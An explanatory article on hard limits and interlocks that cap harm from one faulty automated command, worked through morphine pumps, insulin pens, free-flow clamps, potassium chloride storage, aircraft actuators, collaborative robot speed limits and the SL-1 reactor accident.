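# Hard physical and procedural limits on harm from a single faulty automated action

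## What a hard limit is and what it can promise

A hard limit is a bound on an automated system that the system's controller cannot exceed or override while the limit is working. The controller is the person, program or AI model that decides on an action and issues the command. Engineers put hard limits on hospital pumps, robots and payment systems because a controller will sometimes issue a wrong command, and the limit caps the damage that command can do.

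A soft limit is weaker than a hard limit because it only raises a warning, which the user can override. Many infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, have both kinds. Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, describe pumps that check each programmed rate against preset limits for the drug and the ward. A clinician can override a soft limit by confirming the entry but cannot override a hard one.

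Whether a limit is hard also depends on who gives the command. OpenAnesthesia notes that pumps that patients operate themselves have a key lock so that only authorized staff can program them. The dose setting is therefore a hard limit for the patient, but a nurse with the key can change it.

### Rarer errors and smaller errors

Training, clearer displays and better software reduce the harm from wrong commands by making errors rarer. A hard limit reduces the harm the worst error can do, but does not change how often errors happen. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) treats the two approaches as parts of one chain, in which early barriers prevent an accident and later ones limit its consequences. Its example is the Titanic, whose owners carried too few lifeboats because the ship had watertight compartments.

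Anesthetists have disagreed over whether safety efforts should focus on staff or equipment. In *Programming errors from patient-controlled analgesia* (Lederer, Benzer and colleagues, 2003), an exchange of letters about a fatal pump error, two correspondents listed stress, fatigue, illness and emotional upset among the causes of mistakes and urged staff to avoid such states when programming pumps. The researchers who had published the case replied that most of these factors are beyond anyone's control and that designers have to allow for them. A contributor to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2000) had similarly argued that attentive, well-trained people still make mistakes, so good equipment also minimizes the consequences of those they miss.

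The two approaches call for different evidence. Showing that errors have become rarer requires counting them, and the counts are often too small to be conclusive. One hospital stopped making up morphine syringes for each child's weight and used standard strengths instead. Reported incidents then fell from 34 to 20, according to *Standardised concentrations of morphine infusions for nurse/patient-controlled analgesia use in children*. This 41.2% drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), so the change may well have helped, but the hospital cannot be sure. Reports of a wrong dose given to a patient disappeared, while reports of wrong or missing expiry dates rose from two to five.

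A cap on the dose needs no such count. If *a* is the amount that the controller commands and *c* is the cap, then

effect of one action = min(*a*, *c*).

With a cap of 10 units, a command for 4 produces 4 and a command for 4,000 produces 10. If a larger amount never does less harm than a smaller one, a single excessive command cannot do more harm than *c* units do. This holds regardless of the probability or cause of the error. Doyle, another correspondent in Lederer and colleagues, lists several ways a pump can receive a press that the patient never made, including a short circuit in the button and a relative pressing it for someone too sleepy to do so. The cap on each dose is the same in all of these cases.

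This matters most where nobody has a good estimate of the error rate. Hansson distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or too imprecise to use, and argues that most engineering decisions involve uncertainty. He imagines a ship that a careful analysis has found to be practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He says a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong.

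Hard limits also block large commands that are correct. The argument so far ignores this drawback, so it would justify almost any barrier. The bound holds regardless of how often the controller errs, but deciding whether it is worth the drawback usually requires at least a rough estimate of that error rate.

### A morphine pump

Patient-controlled analgesia lets a hospital patient take small doses of a painkiller by pressing a button. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia* (Grass, 2005) describes how the pump works. Each successful press releases a fixed demand dose and starts a lockout interval, during which further presses release nothing. Some pumps also allow a limit on the total dose over one or four hours.

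A pump might hold morphine at 1 mg per mL, with a demand dose of 1 mg, a lockout of 6 minutes and a four-hour maximum of 30 mg. These ordinary settings match those in GlobalRPH's *PCA*, an online drug reference, which gives 1 mg as the usual dose, 6 to 8 minutes as the lockout and 30 mg as the four-hour maximum for patients who are not used to opioids. The demand dose is a per-action cap, the most that one command can release. The lockout is a rate limit, which bounds how many actions can occur in a given time. The four-hour maximum is a cumulative cap, which bounds the total over a period, however many actions produce it.

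Suppose that somebody keeps pressing the button, or that a faulty button keeps registering presses. Each dose is 1 mg, and the pump can release one every 6 minutes, or 10 mg an hour. Over four hours the patient could receive 40 mg, but the four-hour maximum limits the total to 30 mg. The pump releases the thirtieth dose 174 minutes after the first, then nothing for the rest of the four hours.

Clinicians disagree about whether those last 10 mg are worth blocking. Supporters of the four-hour limit consider it an extra safeguard. Critics, Grass reports, reply that no data show any benefit and that a patient who reaches the limit probably needs more pain relief. The arithmetic establishes the most that the pump will deliver, but not whether patients do better with the limit.

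Evidence on the size of the single dose is limited. Grass describes a trial that randomly assigned 75 patients to 1 mg of morphine every 6 minutes, 1.5 mg every 9 minutes or 2 mg every 12 minutes. All three settings allow the same 10 mg an hour, so the trial comes close to isolating the effect of the per-action cap. Morphine use, pain relief and side effects did not differ between the groups. Two patients needed an antidote for slowed breathing, one in each of the larger-dose groups, and the investigators concluded that 1 mg might be the safest starting dose, but two events are weak support for that conclusion. Patients on the smallest dose also made more presses that delivered no morphine, which is a drawback of a tight cap.

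### Clipping, refusing and stopping

A limit can respond to an excessive command in three ways, all of which keep a single action at or below the cap. Clipping reduces the command to the cap and carries out the reduced command, as in the formula above. Refusing carries out none of an excessive command, so the effect is *a* if *a* is no greater than *c*, and zero otherwise. Stopping also produces zero effect, and it blocks later commands until somebody or something restarts the system.

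Clipping still carries out part of the action, so it suits quantities of which a part is useful, such as the speed of a motor. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, describes filters that change a proposed movement by the smallest amount that makes it permissible. For a single quantity with a single ceiling, that rule reduces to min(*a*, *c*). But a payment clipped to $10,000 does not settle a bill for $50,000, and a controller that isn't told about the clipping will continue as though the bill had been paid in full.

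The morphine pump gives no dose for a press during the lockout or after the total has reached 30 mg. Withholding the dose leaves no half-finished action, but staff still have to notice that it was withheld. According to Grass, most pumps sound a nonspecific alarm, and nurses typically do not recognize that the one-hour or four-hour limit has set it off.

An experimental pump in *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* monitors the patient's pulse and blood oxygen, pauses when they cross a safety threshold, and uses a longer lockout when it restarts. The pausing mechanism is an interlock, a device that blocks or stops an action unless a stated condition holds.

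How well stopping a system prevents harm depends on the state it leaves the system in. In a safe state, the stopped system does no harm. A paused morphine pump comes close, since the patient may be in pain but receives no more opioid. Many machines can't easily reach a safe state. Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, and that cutting the power to a robot may release the load it is carrying.

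### The same pump with a stronger drug

The pump's motor moves liquid, and its software converts milligrams into millilitres using the concentration that a nurse has entered. If the entry is wrong, the patient receives

programmed dose × (actual concentration ÷ entered concentration).

Morphine at 5 mg per mL is a normal hospital preparation. Alberta Health Services' *PCA Adult Standard Order Set* lists it in a 100 mL bag, and the printed choices include a 1 mg dose and a 6-minute lockout. Suppose a nurse loads this solution but leaves the pump's concentration setting at 1 mg per mL.

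| Constant pressing | Volume delivered | Morphine on the pump's record | Morphine the patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One press | 1 mL | 1 mg | 5 mg |
| One hour | 10 mL | 10 mg | 50 mg |
| Four hours, with the maximum | 30 mL | 30 mg | 150 mg |
| Four hours, without the maximum | 40 mL | 40 mg | 200 mg |

When a pump is loaded with a drug five times as concentrated as its setting, it still enforces every cap in millilitres, but each cap is five times too high in milligrams. The pump has not malfunctioned, and its record looks normal. The letters in Lederer and colleagues concern a death of this kind: a young woman received 5 mg per mL morphine after a Caesarean delivery from a pump set to 1 mg per mL. One correspondent, Lamb, argued that the main lesson was in the response to a patient who was snoring loudly and could not be roused. An alert nurse might have saved her, but by then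 staff had to detect an overdose that the pump's limits should have made impossible.

### Three conditions

The example points to three conditions on which any hard limit depends.

*The limit bounds the quantity that does the harm.* A limit in millilitres limits the milligrams delivered only if the concentration is right. Even milligrams are a proxy, because the drug slows a patient's breathing through its effect in the brain. Motamed (2022), in *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain*, explains the lockout by the roughly six minutes that morphine takes to reach its maximum concentration, so that one dose peaks before the next arrives. The lockout spaces the doses but does not keep them from adding up, because the drug lingers. Grass cites work in which a single dose stayed above 80% of its peak concentration in the brain and spinal cord for 96 minutes,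 enough time for about 16 more doses at six-minute intervals. Halliwell, in *Patient-controlled analgesia*, cites a simulation in which the concentration at the site of action peaked only 8 to 24 hours after treatment began.

Robots raise a similar problem. Gao and colleagues observe that a robot can stay within its force and speed limits and still carry a cup to a destination that an attacker has chosen. Force limits bound the injury from a collision, but they don't control where the cup ends up.

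*Every route to the harm passes through the limit.* A patient on a pump may also receive opioids from a nurse, or from a doctor who does not know about the pump. The one-hour maximum in UCSF's *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)* covers part of this risk by counting button doses, any continuous infusion and the extra doses that clinicians give. A limit on button doses alone would not restrict those extra doses. The starting settings for morphine are 1 mg per press, a 10-minute lockout and a maximum of 10 mg an hour. Constant pressing uses 6 mg of that maximum, leaving room for one clinician's dose of up to 4 mg.

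The drug can also reach the patient in ways that the pump's software does not control. Doyle's list in Lederer and colleagues includes siphoning, in which air enters through a crack in the drug cartridge and the liquid runs freely into the patient. Dose settings do not limit this flow, but some manufacturers fit a valve to guard against it.

*The limit works when a dangerous command arrives.* Doyle also lists hardware failures and errors in software design. Engineers express this weakness as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work when needed. The controller's error rate therefore still matters. If a limit fails on one demand in a thousand, a controller that issues a thousand excessive commands a day will get past it about once a day, while one that issues a single excessive command a year will rarely do so.

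That estimate assumes independence, meaning that one fault cannot disable both the controller and the limit on it. Gao and colleagues warn that shared power, memory, scheduling or position estimates can disable a robot's decision-making model and its safeguards together. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for one event that disables several safeguards at once. The wrong concentration is a clear example, because the cap on each dose and the four-hour maximum both depend on that number. A single wrong entry makes both limits five times too loose.

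### What counts as one action

The wrong entry also shows why "one action" needs a definition. The nurse made one mistake, and the pump repeated it with every press, up to 30 times in four hours. A limit that treats each press as a separate action allows 5 mg each time and doesn't restrict the total dose.

A single error can also affect several people. *Serious Adverse Events after a Single Shot of Intrathecal Morphine* describes a hospital in The Hague where the pharmacy prepared one batch of spinal injections incorrectly in 2019. Six patients received syringes from that batch within about a week. Staff gave each injection separately, but one preparation error affected all six.

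To limit harm, it is most useful to count as one action everything that follows from one decision before a person or an independent device checks the result. The cap then has to apply to the sum of the effects, because if one command sets off *n* effects and each has its own cap *c*, the total can reach *n* × *c*. If a server sends a faulty setting to 50 morphine pumps, they could deliver 1,500 mg across the hospital in four hours without any pump exceeding its 30 mg maximum.

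The total that needs a limit depends on the harm. An overdose harms an individual patient, so each patient needs a limit in milligrams, and a hospital-wide limit on morphine cannot replace it. The number of patients that one bad setting can affect needs a separate cap.

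## Limiting how much one action can release or move

The size, strength or contents of a piece of equipment can cap what a single command does. A syringe that holds 1 mL cannot inject 2 mL, and a motor too weak to break a bone cannot do so whatever command it receives. Someone still has to choose the limit, but little can go wrong with it after that because it needs no sensor or calculation at the moment of the error.

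### Doses fixed by the device

An adrenaline auto-injector is a spring-driven pen that people with severe allergies carry. The manufacturer fills it with a single dose, commonly 0.3 mg for an adult. The user decides when and where to inject, but not how much. The manufacturer also fixes the concentration, so the user cannot make the mistake that loosened every limit on the morphine pump. The user can still inject into the wrong place, such as a thumb, or inject again with another pen.

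Insulin needs a different design because doses vary widely between patients and between meals. The user of an insulin pen turns a dial to the required number of units, and the dial stops at a maximum, which is 60 or 80 units on common pens. Manufacturers set that maximum for people who need large doses. For everybody else the cap is loose, and the arithmetic is simple:

largest overdose from one injection = cap ÷ intended dose.

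A pen that delivers at most 60 units per injection limits a patient who needs 40 units to 1.5 times the right dose, but a patient who needs 6 units can still receive 10 times the right dose. Tenfold errors are a realistic worry because a handwritten "6U", with U for units, can look like 60. Neither this pen nor an 80-unit pen would prevent that error, since both can deliver 60 units in one injection.

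A pen that stopped at 15 units would limit the same patient's worst single error to 2.5 times the intended dose, but the patient on 40 units would need three injections for every dose. If manufacturers sold both pens, the protection would depend on someone giving each patient the right one.

### Clamps against free flow

Many infusion pumps move fluid by squeezing a flexible tube. While the tube is in the pump, the squeezing mechanism also stops fluid from flowing through on its own. If someone takes the tube out of the pump, gravity can empty the bag into the patient, a fault that hospitals call free flow.

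*Advancing Patient Safety Through Better Designs or Processes*, from ECRI, an American organization that evaluates medical equipment, describes a 1991 case. A nurse's aide was moving a woman in labour to the delivery room and switched off the pump that was giving her Pitocin, a drug that speeds up contractions. The aide then removed the tube from the pump without closing the tube's manual clamp. The drug kept flowing, but it no longer passed through the pump, so the pump's dose settings could not limit it. The mother received nearly 35 times the prescribed amount, and her baby died four days later.

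The remedy is a clamp that closes by itself when the tube leaves the pump. ECRI had warned about free flow in 1982, but hospitals were slow to replace their equipment. An estimated 200,000 pumps still lacked this inexpensive part when the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, sent a warning to more than 5,000 of them, according to Infection Control Today's *Malfunctioning IV devices prove fatal*. In nearly every case of harm, a nurse had failed to attach a manual clamp. Starting in January 2003, the Joint Commission made protection against free flow an accreditation goal. The goal covers all general-use pumps and all pumps for patient-controlled analgesia, according to the text reproduced by ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organization.

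Automatic clamps have not ended the problem. TechNation reported that ECRI ranked infusion errors as the top health technology hazard for 2017, partly because staff sometimes unknowingly defeat a safety mechanism. Jamison (2016), in *Intravenous Medication Administration Potential for Harm*, calls the mechanisms effective but lists ways they can fail, including a wrongly loaded tube and a damaged part that keeps the clamp from engaging.

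If the clamp fails, the only remaining limit is the amount of drug in the bag. A 100 mL bag of the stronger morphine solution holds 500 mg, far more than the pump would release in four hours. A smaller bag would reduce the worst case, though nurses would have to change it more often.

### Removing concentrated potassium chloride from wards

Potassium chloride corrects a shortage of potassium in the blood. Hospitals dilute it and give it slowly, because a rapid injection of the concentrated solution stops the heart. For decades many wards kept vials of the concentrated solution on the shelf and diluted it as needed.

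Relias Media's *Keep close tabs on your KCl*, an American trade newsletter, put deaths from accidental injection of concentrated potassium chloride at 5 to 10 a year. Staff most often mistook the vial for saline, the blood thinner heparin or the diuretic furosemide, because the packaging looked similar. Keeping concentrated vials on the nursing unit contributed to every case that the Joint Commission investigated. In 1991, after 40 to 50 deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration required distinctive packaging. The newsletter appeared after that change and still described deaths as happening every year, which suggests that distinctive packaging was not enough.

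Removing vials of concentrated potassium chloride from a ward leaves none within reach. One hospital removed them after a patient died from an injection of potassium chloride given instead of a diuretic. Brauer and Rendell-Baker (1990), in *Potassium, Epi Removed to Prevent Accidental Misuse*, report that the hospital looked for situations on the ward or in the operating room where the concentrated solution would be needed immediately and found none. Its pharmacy could prepare diluted bags around the clock. Joint Commission standards have restricted ward storage since 2003. An official Australian alert that year, summarized in NPS MedicineWise's *High risk medication alert intravenous potassium chloride*, also said that wards should not stock the ampoules, with separate provisions for critical-care areas.

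The later record looks much better. *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life*, a consultancy's article, cites a report from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) of the first accidental death from a direct injection of potassium chloride in 14 years. At the old rate of at least 5 deaths a year, 14 years would have brought about 70. Even if ISMP had heard of only one death in ten, it would have expected seven reports, and the chance of receiving none would be below one in a thousand. So deaths probably did fall. Removal may not explain the whole fall, since packaging changed and ready-diluted bags became more common over the same period.

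The death that ended the 14 years also shows how a stock cap can fail when a legitimate request is made in a hurry. The hospital kept its concentrated vials only in the pharmacy, as the standards required. During a resuscitation in intensive care, a pharmacist asked for a vial, and the pharmacy sent it to the patient's room, where somebody injected it undiluted.

A cap on one product in one place does not prevent errors with similar products or mistakes made earlier in the process. ISMP Canada's *Change Management in Response to Preventable Tragedies* (2019) describes the deaths of two children. One child received concentrated potassium phosphate, a different salt from potassium chloride, when somebody used it to flush an intravenous line. The other received ten times the required amount of potassium chloride because of a mistake in preparing the solution. A later note to ACSQHC's *High risk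 medication alert intravenous potassium chloride* (2003), the Australian alert, points to the need for similar safeguards on all concentrated electrolytes.

### Actuators that a pilot can overcome

Caps in medicine usually limit an amount, while caps in aircraft often limit how far or how hard an automatic system can move the controls.

Many helicopters have a stability system that makes small, rapid corrections without moving the pilot's stick. Its actuator sits in the linkage between the stick and the rotor, so the rotor responds to the sum of the pilot's input and the actuator's. Designers often limit the actuator to about 10% of the control's travel, and mechanical stops can enforce that limit whatever signal the computer sends.

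Suppose a control travels 50 mm to either side of neutral, and the actuator can add or subtract 10 mm. If a fault drives the actuator to its forward stop and it sticks there, the pilot can cancel the error by moving the stick 10 mm the other way, and still has 40 mm of travel left in that direction. If the actuator could add or subtract 50 mm, cancelling the same fault would use up all of the pilot's travel in that direction, leaving none to move the control past neutral.

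The small share also gives the pilot more time to react. The aircraft pitches or rolls before the pilot notices that something is wrong, and a 10 mm error disturbs it less in that interval than a 50 mm error would.

Autopilots that move the pilot's own controls need more travel because they have to fly the whole route, so designers usually limit their force instead. The motor drives the control through a clutch that slips when the pilot pushes hard enough. A faulty autopilot can therefore move the control a long way, but the pilot can overpower it.

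Either cap limits only one movement at a time. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the software repeated a limited nose-down movement until the pilots could not counter the combined effect.

### How fast a robot may move near a person

Conventional industrial robots work behind fences because they are strong enough to crush people. Collaborative robots work without fences, so contact with a person is always possible. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, sets limits on force and pressure for each region of the body, an approach called power and force limiting. ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for robot installations, adopted these limits unchanged, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

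The limits are based on the onset of pain, which begins at lower loads than injury. They come largely from a University of Mainz study that measured how much slow, sustained pressure caused pain at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice the force, except on the skull, forehead and face.

Zanella and colleagues use the energy of the contact to derive how fast a robot may move under a given force limit. They treat the robot as a mass *m*<sub>R</sub> moving at speed *v*, the body part as a mass *m*<sub>H</sub> at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring with stiffness *k*.

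As the robot makes contact, the spring compresses and the body part picks up speed. Compression peaks when both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that common speed is

*m*<sub>R</sub>*v* ÷ (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>).

The robot started with kinetic energy ½*m*<sub>R</sub>*v*². At peak compression the two masses together have less than that, and the missing energy is in the spring. Subtracting one from the other gives

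energy in the spring = ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub> ÷ (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>).

The quantity *μ* is the reduced mass of the pair, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*² ÷ 2*k*. Setting the two expressions equal, with *F* at its permitted maximum, gives the highest permissible speed:

*v* = *F* ÷ √(*μk*).

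The body values are in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a sustained force limit of 140 N, which doubles to 280 N for a brief impact. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, *μ* is 10 × 0.6 ÷ 10.6, or 0.566 kg. With the stiffness written as 75,000 N/m,

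*v* = 280 ÷ √(0.566 × 75,000) = 1.36 m/s,

or about 1.4 m/s, roughly walking pace. At that speed the spring absorbs about half a joule and compresses by 3.7 mm. The same robot gets very different limits for other contacts:

| Contact with a 10 kg robot | Force limit | Effective mass of body part | Stiffness | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 1.36 m/s |
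| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.63 m/s |
| Face, free to recoil | 65 N | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.14 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a surface | 140 N | immovable | 75 N/mm | 0.16 m/s |

A trapped hand cannot move away, so its mass is effectively infinite and *μ* becomes the robot's full 10 kg. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives the same 0.16 m/s for a commercial arm of this effective mass.

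The robot's mass matters much more when the hand is trapped. Doubling it to 20 kg lowers the limit for a free hand only from 1.36 to 1.34 m/s, because the light hand is knocked aside at either mass. For a trapped hand, the limit falls from 0.16 to 0.11 m/s. The speed in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the person, so it also depends on the person's movement, which a cap on the robot's speed does not control. If a worker's hand swings toward the robot at 1 m/s, the robot can move at only 0.36 m/s before the impact exceeds the limit.

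Researchers disagree about whether the official method is too lax or too strict. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but still models them as free to recoil. For the hand in this example, that would allow 0.68 m/s, about four times the speed for an immovable hand, and they conclude that the method may underestimate the risk. Svarny and colleagues ran 2,250 test collisions with three robots and found that in some settings the robots could move at up to four times the prescribed speed without exceeding the force limit. The two results are compatible. The formula leaves out padding, which cut impact forces by about 40% in brief collisions, and it leaves out the robot's reaction once it detects a contact. It can therefore be too strict for a padded robot that stops quickly and too lax for an arm that pins a hand to a table. Svarny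 and colleagues recommend measuring the forces in each installation, which seems right given how simple the model is.

A sharp tool changes the result far more than any of these corrections. The body tolerates a certain pressure, so the permissible force shrinks with the area of contact, and Zanella and colleagues show that the permissible speed shrinks in proportion. If 280 N is acceptable over 1 cm², a tool that touches the hand over 0.1 cm² would have to move at 0.14 m/s, and a point of 1 mm² at 1.4 cm/s. A real blade is even more dangerous because it cuts the skin instead of compressing it like a spring. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a weak robot is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems*, guidance from Germany's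 accident insurers, applies the limits to contact with the tool and the workpiece as well as with the arm. The 2025 standard similarly treats only a whole application as collaborative, never a robot on its own.

A light arm and soft padding are physical properties, but the speed limit usually comes from the robot's safety settings. The UR10e, one of the robots Svarny and colleagues tested, has four safety presets. The least restrictive allows the tool 5 m/s and 250 N, and the second most restrictive allows 0.75 m/s and 120 N. Even 0.75 m/s is nearly six times the 0.13 m/s that the formula gives for a hand trapped by this robot. Whoever installs the robot has to work out the right speed limit for the task.

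### The reactor that one control rod could start

Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into a nuclear reactor's core slows the chain reaction and pulling them out speeds it up. A reactor is critical when the reaction just sustains itself. Somewhat beyond that point, power multiplies within thousandths of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene.

SL-1 was a 3-megawatt prototype reactor in Idaho, built to develop a small power plant for remote American military bases. On the evening of January 3, 1961, three operators were reassembling the drive of the central control rod after maintenance. One of them had to lift the rod by hand so that a tool could clamp it. Instructions limited the lift to 4 inches. Tardiff, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), notes in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (1962) that no stop enforced this limit. The operator had to judge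 the height by eye and could have pulled the rod out completely.

Investigators estimated that the reactor became critical with the rod raised 14 to 16 inches, and they found the rod jammed at about 20 inches, though a later history from Idaho National Laboratory, which now runs the site, gives 26¼ inches. The power surge melted fuel and flashed water into steam, which drove a slug of water against the reactor's lid hard enough to throw the whole vessel upward. All three men died. Tardiff puts the energy release at about 300 megawatt-seconds, as much as the reactor produced in 100 seconds at full power. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* gives the peak power as nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the rated power.

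One rod could do this because the designers had kept the core small. The structure had room for 59 fuel assemblies and 9 control rods, but 40 assemblies and 5 rods met the power requirement, and a compact reactor was cheaper to ship to a remote base. With fewer rods, each had more effect, and the central rod had the most. Withdrawing it could make the reactor critical even with the other four fully inserted.

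The margin had also been shrinking. Early in the core's life, the central rod had to rise 19.2 inches to make the reactor critical. That distance fell to 16.1 inches by February 1960 and 14.3 inches by September. Corrosion of the boron strips that absorbed neutrons in the core may have contributed. The permitted lift stayed at 4 inches throughout, so by September the gap between it and the critical position had shrunk by about a third. Staff added cadmium in November to restore some of the margin, but nobody measured the central rod's critical position again.

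Nobody established why the operator raised the rod so far. The control rods had stuck or moved sluggishly 33 times in the last two months of 1960, so he may have pulled hard on a jammed rod that suddenly came free. He probably didn't act out of ignorance, because the investigating board found that all the operators knew the danger. According to Idaho National Laboratory's history, when investigators asked other crew members whether removing the central rod would make the reactor critical, the answer was "Of course!" *Accidents and Destructive Tests*, a review of reactor accidents, counts SL-1 as the third recorded accident in which someone withdrew a rod by hand.

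A cap would have worked whatever the motive was. A physical stop at 4 inches was one option, but a stop protects only while it is fitted, and maintenance crews take equipment apart. The AEC chose to limit the effect of the movement instead. According to Idaho National Laboratory, AEC commissioner Robert Wilson said that in future designs, moving a single rod would not be enough to make a reactor go critical.

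Regulators express the idea through reactivity, a measure of how far a core is above or below critical. A rod's worth is the reactivity that it removes when fully inserted. To a first approximation, a shut-down reactor meets the single-rod rule if

total worth of all rods − worth of the strongest rod > reactivity of the core with no rods in.

The reactor then stays below critical with any one rod fully out, whether somebody pulled it or it never went in. A plant specification on file at the NRC, the AEC's successor as nuclear regulator, excludes the most reactive rod from the calculation of available shutdown capacity. An NRC review plan covers the analysis and experiments an applicant uses to determine that rod's worth.

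The rule covers one rod in a reactor that is shut down, but a single rod can still cause harm during start-up, when others are already out. An older licensing document in the NRC's files considers a case in which an operator withdraws a rod out of sequence and it later drops from the core. The resulting surge could heat the fuel beyond 280 calories per gram, enough to damage it. The safeguard was a device meant to help operators keep to the sequence, but the plant's rules allowed a start-up without it under certain conditions. Once the reactor left the shut-down state, the limit on one rod was therefore procedural rather than hard.

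### What the caps cost

Zanella and colleagues note that a robot that never moves satisfies every contact limit, so how much a cap slows the robot matters as much as how well it protects people. They calculated the slowdown for one commercial arm. If the robot cannot detect which part of a person it might hit, its speed has to be safe for the face, and if it might also trap the person, that speed is about 0.10 m/s. For most of the body, this is 5 to 7% of the speed allowed if the robot could detect what it was about to touch and that the person could recoil. Moving a workpiece one metre then takes 10 seconds instead of less than one.

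Cameras and other sensors can recover much of that speed by relaxing the limit when only an arm or a chest is within reach, but the protection then depends on accurate sensing. If the same cameras guide the robot's task, one fault could cause a wrong movement and also raise its speed limit. Many smaller firms prefer the slow robot, partly because it is simpler and cheaper.

The limits restrict a robot's force as well as its speed. Where a hand might be caught between parts, the robot cannot press them together with more than 140 N, the sustained limit for a hand, which is about the weight of 14 kg. A heavy load lowers the allowed speed further because it adds to the moving mass. The UR10e, carrying its full 12.5 kg, would have to slow from 0.13 to 0.10 m/s to protect a trapped hand. Tasks that need more force or speed have to be done behind a fence.

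In a large gust, a helicopter stability actuator limited to a tenth of the control travel reaches its stop and can correct no further in that direction, so the pilot must make the rest of the correction when the workload is highest. Giving the actuator more travel would help in the gust but make a runaway actuator harder to overcome. In small reactors, the single-rod rule tends to require more control rods or a less reactive core, which adds weight or makes refuelling more frequent. SL-1's designers had reduced both weight and refuelling because the reactor was meant for remote sites.

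A cap has little downside when it blocks something that hardly anybody needs, such as concentrated potassium chloride. Patients need the drug in diluted form, and the hospital that searched for an urgent use of the concentrated vial found none. Capping the dose on an insulin pen is harder because the dose that would kill one patient is another patient's ordinary dinner-time injection, so no single limit on the dial can block one and allow the other.

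## Interlocks that block or stop an action in an unsafe state

Many other actions, like giving a dose of insulin, are safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Opening a supply valve is harmless while a tank is half empty but dangerous once it is full. An interlock blocks or stops the action only when a measured condition indicates that it is unsafe, so it can leave the controller much more freedom than a fixed cap would. But the interlock has to measure that condition, process the result and move a part when the error occurs, and any of those steps can fail.

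### From sensor to reset

Suppose a program fills a tank with solvent by opening and closing a supply valve. An interlock against overfilling starts with a sensor, here a level switch near the top of the tank. The switch has to be separate from the gauge the program uses. If the program and the interlock shared a gauge that stuck at half full, the program would overfill the tank and the interlock would not react.

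The decision logic, which can be a single relay or a dedicated safety computer, compares the sensor's signal with a threshold. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software alone for checks that earlier models had also made in hardware, and it gave several patients massive overdoses.

The final device physically stops the action. For the tank, it is a second valve in the supply pipe. For an electric motor, it is usually a contactor, a heavy switch that a magnetic coil holds closed.

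A latch then keeps the valve shut after the level falls. Without one, the valve would reopen as soon as a little solvent drained away, and the faulty program would keep refilling the tank to the threshold. A person releases the latch with a reset, preferably after finding out why the tank was too full. The reset should only permit filling to resume, and a separate command should start it, so that clearing an alarm doesn't start the flow. The program must not be able to issue the reset, because it could then override the interlock.

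If the level rises by 5 mm a second and the sensor, logic and valve need 12 seconds to cut off the flow, the level can rise another 6 cm after it reaches the switch. The switch therefore has to sit at least 6 cm below the rim.

An interlock can act as a permissive, which is a condition that must hold before an action can start, or as a trip, which ends an action in progress. A microwave oven's door interlock does both, since the oven won't start with the door open and opening the door stops it. For the tank, a permissive might require a closed drain valve before filling begins, while the level switch provides the trip. If the logic checks the drain only at the start, it gives no protection when somebody opens the drain during filling. Trips are usually harder to design than permissives because stopping a process halfway can itself be dangerous.

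### Why loss of power should lead to the safe state

The tank's second valve needs compressed air to stay open. When the interlock trips, it cuts the current to a small electric valve, the air escapes and a spring closes the second valve. A broken wire, a blown fuse, a burnt-out coil or a leaking air line also closes the valve and stops the flow. Engineers call this arrangement de-energize to trip.

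The opposite arrangement uses power to close the valve. Even if it passes every test, a wire can break the day after one and leave the tank unprotected until the next test or overfill reveals the fault. De-energizing to trip turns most of these hidden faults into stoppages that staff notice at once. It also causes more spurious trips, which notes from NTNU, a Norwegian technical university, define as activations without any demand from the process. Spurious trips reduce production, and people whose work they keep interrupting sometimes disable the interlock.

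Some faults remain hidden in either arrangement. A valve can jam open, a contactor's contacts can weld together, and a level switch can stick in its "not full" position.

The safe position also differs from part to part. In a vessel where chemicals react and give off heat, a power failure should close the valve that feeds in more chemicals but open the one that supplies cooling water. Some protective equipment, such as a fire pump, cannot work without power. Designers give it its own power supply and monitor that supply, since a dead battery would otherwise go unnoticed.

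### How often an interlock fails on demand

A jammed valve does no harm until the interlock has to close it. To find such faults, engineers run proof tests, which exercise the whole chain from the sensor to the valve. Let *λ* be the rate of dangerous failures that stay undetected between tests, and *T* the interval between tests. At a time *t* after a successful test, the chance that the interlock has failed is about *λt*. That chance grows from zero to *λT* just before the next test, so on average

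probability of failure on demand = *λT* ÷ 2.

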